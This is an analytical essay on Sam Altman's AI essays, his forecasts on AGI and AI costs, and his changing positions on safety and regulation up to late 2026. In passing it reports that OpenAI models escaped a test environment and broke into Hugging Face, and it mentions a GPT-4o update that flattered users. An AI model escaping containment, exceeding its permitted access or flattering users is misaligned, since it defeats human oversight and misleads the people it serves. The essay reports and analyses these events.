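Near the end Altman writes that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME set this claim beside OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built such a system, Altman told enthusiasts to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune (2025) reported. The two statements are consistent because knowing how to build something is different from having built it, but this also means that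 the first commits him to very little.

Altman also used a looser definition of AGI in *Three Observations*, in February, one that doesn't mention autonomy or "most economically valuable work". In a footnote, he denied any intention of changing the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The models of late 2026 arguably meet the February definition, but they do not yet meet the traditional one.

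### Three claims about the economics of AI

*Three Observations* is the most quantitative of the four essays. Altman first claims that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If a $100 million model is at level 8, a $1 billion model is at level 9 and a $10 billion model is at level 10. The step from 8 to 9 costs an extra $900 million, and the equal step from 9 to 10 costs an extra $9 billion. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are predictable, but it also means that returns diminish steeply.

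The research behind the claim measured how well models predict text, which is narrower than intelligence. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing power, a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether an 11% drop in error always makes a model smarter by the same amount depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

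Altman then turns to prices. He estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and his example is that the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's launch prices per million tokens don't bear this out:

| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Fall from GPT-4's price |
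|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold and 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold and 100-fold |

The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Epoch AI, which combines input and output prices into one number, lists GPT-4 at $37.50, GPT-4o at $7.50 and GPT-4o mini at $0.26, so the price fell 5-fold to GPT-4o and about 143-fold to the mini version. Altman probably left out the word "mini". There is some case for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which beat the original GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the price fell about fourfold a year if the comparison is with GPT-4o, and about fortyfold a year if it is with GPT-4o mini.

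Independent estimates vary just as much. Epoch AI found yearly price declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the level of performance, and cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is a better measure because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. It finds that, for the models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes about threefold to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Altman's tenfold is therefore at the optimistic end of a reasonable range.

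People's bills have not fallen at that rate, because people don't keep buying the same level of AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose as developers moved to larger models that reason for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices within market tiers, whose models improve over time. The price of a mid-tier model halved every 1.55 years, about the same rate as Moore's law, which Altman describes as a doubling every 18 months. He had called the fall in AI prices "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law.

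The last of the three claims is that the socioeconomic value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". Altman concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, and this conclusion depends almost entirely on the claim. For example, three successive steps in intelligence might cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, while the value of the result grows fivefold per step, from $4 billion to $20 billion to $100 billion. Value would be growing exponentially, but the first step would return four times its cost, the second would return twice its cost, and the third would only break even. A fourth step would lose half the investment. Value has to grow at least tenfold per step to keep pace with these costs. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten.

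Altman gives no data for this claim and no way to measure it. It could be true over some range of ability. An agent that does nine-tenths of a job may still need an expert beside it, so a small gain that lets it finish the job can free the expert's time and create a lot of value. But value to society is not the same as income for the developer. Altman's claim that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year makes his case for investment harder to defend, because if it is right, the developer has only a short time to earn its money back before rivals sell the same thing for a tenth of the price.

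### A singularity that feels ordinary

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and in theory a traveller could cross it without noticing. Altman thinks something similar is happening to us, as wonders "become routine, and then table stakes". In his example, people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

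He expects progress to speed up because AI helps with AI research, which could let researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since it is not yet a system rewriting its own code. He also expects a boost from the money AI earns, which pays for more data centres, and from robots that may one day build more robots and chip factories. Still, he expects living through all this to feel "impressive but manageable", since exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

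That is a correct description of an exponential curve, but it undermines his opening. An exponential looks the same from every point, so somebody in 1990 or 2010 would also have seen a flat past and a steep future, and no point stands out as an event horizon. The feedback loops would produce a different curve. If capability A grows in proportion to itself, dA/dt = kA, growth is exponential. If more capable systems also raise the rate of growth, so that dA/dt = kA^(1+ε) with ε above zero, then A becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing physical would follow that equation to the end, but the stronger the self-improvement, the less reason there is to expect a smooth curve that people can adapt to as they always have. Altman predicts both the feedback loops and a smooth curve without explaining how they fit together.

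In July 2026 he went further, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that he was wrong on both parts of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They point out that today's models cannot change their own weights, the numbers that training sets. The models that broke into Hugging Face were the same afterwards as before, and making a better one takes another training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that intelligence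 is a single scale on which machines could overtake people, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

Models with frozen weights can still take part in self-improvement if each one helps to build its successor, which is the process Altman described. People still start each training run, and that matters a great deal for control but much less for speed. The objection to a single ladder of intelligence is fair against loose talk of machines being "smarter than humans", but an AI could speed up research enormously while remaining hopeless at things children do easily.

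There is real but limited evidence of how much the loop has sped up progress. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the same question at Anthropic and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Much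 of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

A doubling would be remarkable and would justify calling this an early form of recursive self-improvement, but it is still well short of ten years' research in one. People also have not lost control in Vinge's sense. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that humans had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes a problem with any gradual singularity, which is that people can count each new capability as a further sign of it. The claim that we are "past the event horizon" might be true, but no ordinary event would show it to be false.

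### What had happened by December 2026

In "Reflections", Altman wrote that 2025 might see the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did enter everyday use that year, and by November Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The effect on output is less clear. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The evidence for a material change in companies' output comes mostly from 2026.

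In *Three Observations*, Altman imagined a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks "up to a couple of days long". METR measures something close to this with its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. When he wrote, the best models managed about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the leading model at about five hours at the start of 2026 and its successor at roughly 12, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that errors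 in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though they would hardly affect the rate of doubling. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Real work is harder than METR's tests, most of which have answers that a computer can check. In November OpenAI published figures for its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area, the software that runs OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these internal results with extrapolations from METR's chart at the stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about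 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that were impossible as given. But the gap fits Altman's description fairly well, because he had said that such an agent would need lots of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

His best forecast was that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In the autumn of 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he still spoke only of a "glimmer" of new science in GPT-5. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely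 new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with AI.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Half right: agents arrived, but their effect on output that year is unclear |
| The cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | Every year | Roughly right, at the high end of careful estimates |
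| Software agents handle tasks of a couple of days | "Eventually" | Reached in METR's tests at 50% success, but not reliably in everyday work |
| Systems figure out novel insights | 2026 | Right |
| Robots do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", most naturally 2030 to 2032 | Open |
| Anyone can command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due, and hard to measure |

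Some of these forecasts could hardly have failed. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, so the forecast for 2027 means something only if Altman had general-purpose robots in mind, as his remarks about humanoids suggest. Even the forecast of "novel insights" was easy to meet as he worded it. A month before he published the essay, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. The proofs of 2026 would have satisfied a much stricter wording. The forecast of a tenfold fall in cost was riskier because he gave a number and a period, which anyone can check against price data.

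The forecast of superintelligence is the hardest to prove wrong. If superintelligence arrives by 2032, Altman will have been right, but he also wrote that it might take longer, so missing that date would not refute him.

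## How the posts' treatment of danger changed, and how critics explain it

The optimism of the 2025 essays depends on a theory of safety that Altman had developed since 2022. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April of that year, Altman explained that it was starting with a limited research launch so that more researchers and artists could help find ways to reduce the harms and the public would have time to adjust. OpenAI usually calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems early and in steps. By January 2025, in "Reflections", he considered gradual public release "the best way to make an AI system safe", whereas in 2015 he had suggested that advanced systems might have to stay on computers cut off from every network.

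In *Three Observations*, a month after "Reflections", Altman wrote that there was "a balance between safety and individual empowerment". He expected some unpopular safety restrictions, but he wanted to lean towards empowerment as AGI came closer. The other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI to control people through mass surveillance. This danger differs from the one in "Machine intelligence", where the threat was the machine itself. Giving people more control over AI may protect them from a government, but it does little to protect them from a system that nobody can control.

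*The Gentle Singularity* proposes two steps. Developers first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling at the expense of what they would want on reflection. The example is odd because such a feed does what its owner built it to do. None of his three 2025 essays mentions extinction.

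### Can developers solve alignment first and still release early?

The two ideas are compatible if the guarantee applies only to superintelligence. OpenAI could release weaker systems, learn from their failures, and hold back the strongest ones until it had solved alignment. Altman seems to have meant something like this, but he does not say in the essay how capable systems could become before releases had to stop, or what should happen if alignment turned out to be very hard.

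There are good arguments for early release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on OpenAI's site in February 2023, Altman argued that the safest course was probably for AGI to arrive fairly soon and then improve slowly. If developers waited, computing power would accumulate, and the eventual jump could be larger and more sudden. Release also reveals faults that testing misses. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Six weeks later, Altman warned in *The Gentle Singularity* that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a great deal of harm.

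Developers can learn from gradual release only through mistakes that they notice and can reverse. They learn little about a stronger successor from a model that behaves well because it is too weak to do otherwise. Release also affects competitors. Under the Alignment Forum's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, one commenter wrote that ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race between developers, shortening the time available and making coordination harder. Gradual release also offers no protection against accidents before release, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

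The order of the two steps is also a problem, because if one company aligns a superintelligence before anyone distributes it, that company alone controls it for a while. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory post written after a discussion with Altman about AGI, compares this with revolutions that promise freedom and often end in authoritarian rule. On this view, developers have to plan for wide distribution from the start. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* similarly calls a future with widely shared power "the safer future". But if distribution is itself a safety measure, it can't wait until alignment is finished, even though distributing an unaligned superintelligence might be disastrous. Altman does not address this conflict in the essay.

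Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the plan contradictory. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he doubts that individual users can have much freedom to direct AI systems if those systems all act on what humanity collectively wants. Altman writes that users would be free within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Laws work in roughly the same way, so the two aims don't strictly contradict each other. But the bounds then become the most important part of the plan, and Altman leaves them to a conversation he hopes the world will start. Mowshowitz objects that Altman is calling for this conversation while avoiding it himself.

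Mowshowitz also rejects Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, because nobody adapts to being killed or to losing the resources they need to live. He doubts the merge because of what happened in chess. After computers overtook people, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a short time, but then the human stopped adding anything. Chess has a fixed goal, though, and in much of life people also have to decide what the goal should be. Altman and Pachocki made this point in a 2026 post covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, writing that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". That role would give people a purpose, but only if they are still in charge, which Mowshowitz doubts.

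Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Altman on policy. Altman writes in the essay that a richer world could consider new policy ideas, but he doesn't name any. Mowshowitz thinks he has a good reason, because some of these ideas would force people to trade away things they hold sacred, and anyone who proposes such a trade before it is clearly necessary will be attacked. One reader replied that Altman seems instead to be pretending that no such trades exist.

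### From licences to "disastrous", and back to limits

Altman's views on regulation changed more sharply than his essays suggest. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should require independent audits and create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Smaller projects would be exempt from licences and audits. They did not want to stop development altogether, because they thought that would take something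 like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

That month Altman also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a hearing on 8 May 2025 about a European-style system of government approval before release, he said it would be "disastrous" and asked for one light federal framework instead. The hearing took place nine days after OpenAI finished withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, and about a month before Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*.

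The change could have been sincere. In 2015, Altman thought American companies were far enough ahead to keep their lead under a little regulation. By May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that competed with OpenAI's best, and he told senators that America's lead was not large. A smaller lead makes regulation more likely to put American companies behind, but it doesn't make AI less dangerous, and the danger had been his reason for wanting licences.

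In 2026 Altman moved back towards restrictions. The Decoder reported that he and Pachocki wanted an international body that could slow AI development. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this would end the development of powerful models, because nobody can show that their risk is zero. His practical test was looser, requiring companies to train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

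| Date | Occasion | What Altman supported | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | "Machine intelligence, part 2" | Monitoring, and safeguards beyond a checkpoint | A new US agency |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate testimony | Licences, safety standards and audits for the most capable models | A new US agency |
| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Inspections and audits, possibly a cap on yearly growth in capability | An international authority |
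| 8 May 2025 | Senate testimony | One light set of national rules, without approval before release | The federal government |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council | Common standards for testing and human oversight, and fast incident reports | Countries, which would verify compliance |
| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Limits on capability that rise as safeguards improve | Not stated |

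### The posts and proposals of 2026

The untitled post of 10 April 2026 is the most personal of the later posts. Hours earlier, a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Semafor reported that the suspect had recently written about his fear that AI would lead to human extinction. Altman included a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that "power cannot be too concentrated", lines that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) urged readers to read slowly.

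He also tried to explain the feuds between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that AGI has a "'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things". The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* corrupts nearly everyone who holds it. Altman added that he meant the ambition of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself. As a remedy, he proposed sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic institutions stronger than companies.

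Critics had already applied this image to Altman. After he appeared at the TED conference in 2025, *OpenAI #13* listed eight ways the ring might have corrupted him. A reader replied that the list left out the worst one, the agreements that let OpenAI take back equity from former employees who criticised it. In the April post Altman admitted to many mistakes. Kotova, in *The ring of power pushes insanity*, reports that he regretted his aversion to conflict and his behaviour towards the board that fired him. He had expressed a more general regret about that episode in "Reflections".

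Sixteen days later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Resilience means preparing society for new risks, for example by developing defences that work against any engineered germ. Altman described this as an expansion of iterative deployment and said release was not the company's only safety strategy. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". *The Gentle Singularity* has no such stopping condition. Altman could now imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience", whereas in *Three Observations* he had leaned towards empowerment.

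On 30 November he and Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles. The first is that limits on how capable superintelligence may be, relative to people, can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer must show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

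They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Perplexity is convenient because researchers can calculate it on any text, but it suits this purpose badly. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, so a perplexity score can't measure how far a model is ahead of people at anything else. Training by trial and error can also make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without lowering its perplexity.

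Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh in principle, since a threshold that nobody may pass without proof of safety could stop a project permanently, but he has a point in practice because a company that judges its own proof can always decide that it has passed. The May 2023 proposal was stronger on this point because it included inspectors who could enter a laboratory.

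### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of these shifts is commercial. Altman warned of extinction before he had an AI company, and turned to abundance once he had one that needed enormous amounts of capital. A private email offers some support for this reading. In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a model openly would discourage rivals from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, posted the email after Musk's lawsuit had made it public. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, adds OpenAI's lobbying record, which he thinks makes Altman's praise of democratic oversight hollow. The company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill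 that would limit its liability for serious harm.

Self-interest explains May 2023 less well. OpenAI led a booming market, yet its chief executive asked for inspections and signed a warning about extinction. A common reply is that licences protect established companies from new ones. This has some merit, but the proposal exempted small projects and would have weighed most heavily on OpenAI and its largest rivals. The pause of September 2026 also fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". After such a pause, shared limits would help OpenAI by binding its competitors too, so a cynic can also attribute the November proposal to self-interest, but the explanation is hard to test if it accounts for both alarm and reassurance so easily.

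Musk has made a more personal version of the charge. In his first complaint against OpenAI, filed in February 2024, he quoted Altman's 2015 claim about the greatest threat to humanity and alleged that Altman had pretended to share his fears to win his support. The dates are consistent with this, since Altman's posts came after Musk's public warning and shortly before the two began to discuss a joint project. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman praised the same book in his post, so a shared source explains the resemblance equally well. Altman also repeated the warning in 2023, when Musk was a rival whose support he was no longer seeking. The court did not settle whether Altman was sincere, because in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict.

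A kinder explanation is that Altman learned from real systems. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In *Our principles* Altman calls this fear "a misplaced worry" and says it led the company to iterative deployment. The events of 2026 also fit this explanation, since he called for restraint at the UN two months after the Hugging Face break-in. It does not explain well why the fears of 2015 eased, because they concerned machines far more capable than any that OpenAI had released by 2025. Millions of harmless conversations with ChatGPT could reasonably make somebody less worried about misuse of today's models, but they provide little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

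Other critics think that Altman changes his message to suit the moment. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, takes the essay seriously but notes that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer" and that the essay's title is already part of the persuasion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords* (2026) more harshly describes many of his statements as pitches and the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". The second description is unfair, because the essay predicts the loss of whole classes of jobs. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI also changes its message, telling recruits that it will probably build transformative AI while telling the public and regulators that it isn't making anything dangerous.

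OpenAI's own publications offer some support for this. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published five months after *The Gentle Singularity*, the company remarked in much the same tone on how little daily life had changed since machines learned to converse. But it also called the risks of superintelligence potentially "catastrophic", a word that Altman's essay does not use. Newton makes a similar point about April 2026, when Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after years of using such rhetoric himself. In a podcast the year before, Altman had compared the work on AI to the Manhattan Project. Still, a person can consistently call a technology dangerous and ask people not to firebomb houses. The timing of the November proposal looks more calculated. Landymore (2026) points out in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it appeared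 a few hours after Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. But Pachocki had proposed shared limits a week earlier, so Altman did not invent the idea that day. Attention to the audience explains the tone and timing of a post better than it explains why certain proposals recur.

Those returning proposals are the best evidence that Altman has changed less than his critics think. He allowed for a barely perceptible takeoff in 2015 and described a gradual merge in 2017, so the gentle singularity was not a new idea. The thresholds of November 2026 resemble the checkpoints of 2015. His fear of concentrated power also appears in OpenAI's founding announcement and again in an August 2026 interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), where he said that "society and the model will evolve together". But continuity does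 not explain the change in emphasis well. In 2015 he said a good outcome was "not the default case", while in June 2025 he said living through the singularity would "probably" feel manageable. Continuity also cannot explain how he went from asking for licences to calling prior approval disastrous.

Altman says OpenAI's aims have stayed the same while its methods have changed as it learned. "Our vision won't change; our tactics will continue to evolve", he wrote in "Reflections". In *Our principles* he promised that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, and gave GPT-2 as an example of a lesson learned. That example explains why he came to favour early release, but he does not explain there why he dropped his 2023 proposal to the Senate for a licensing agency.
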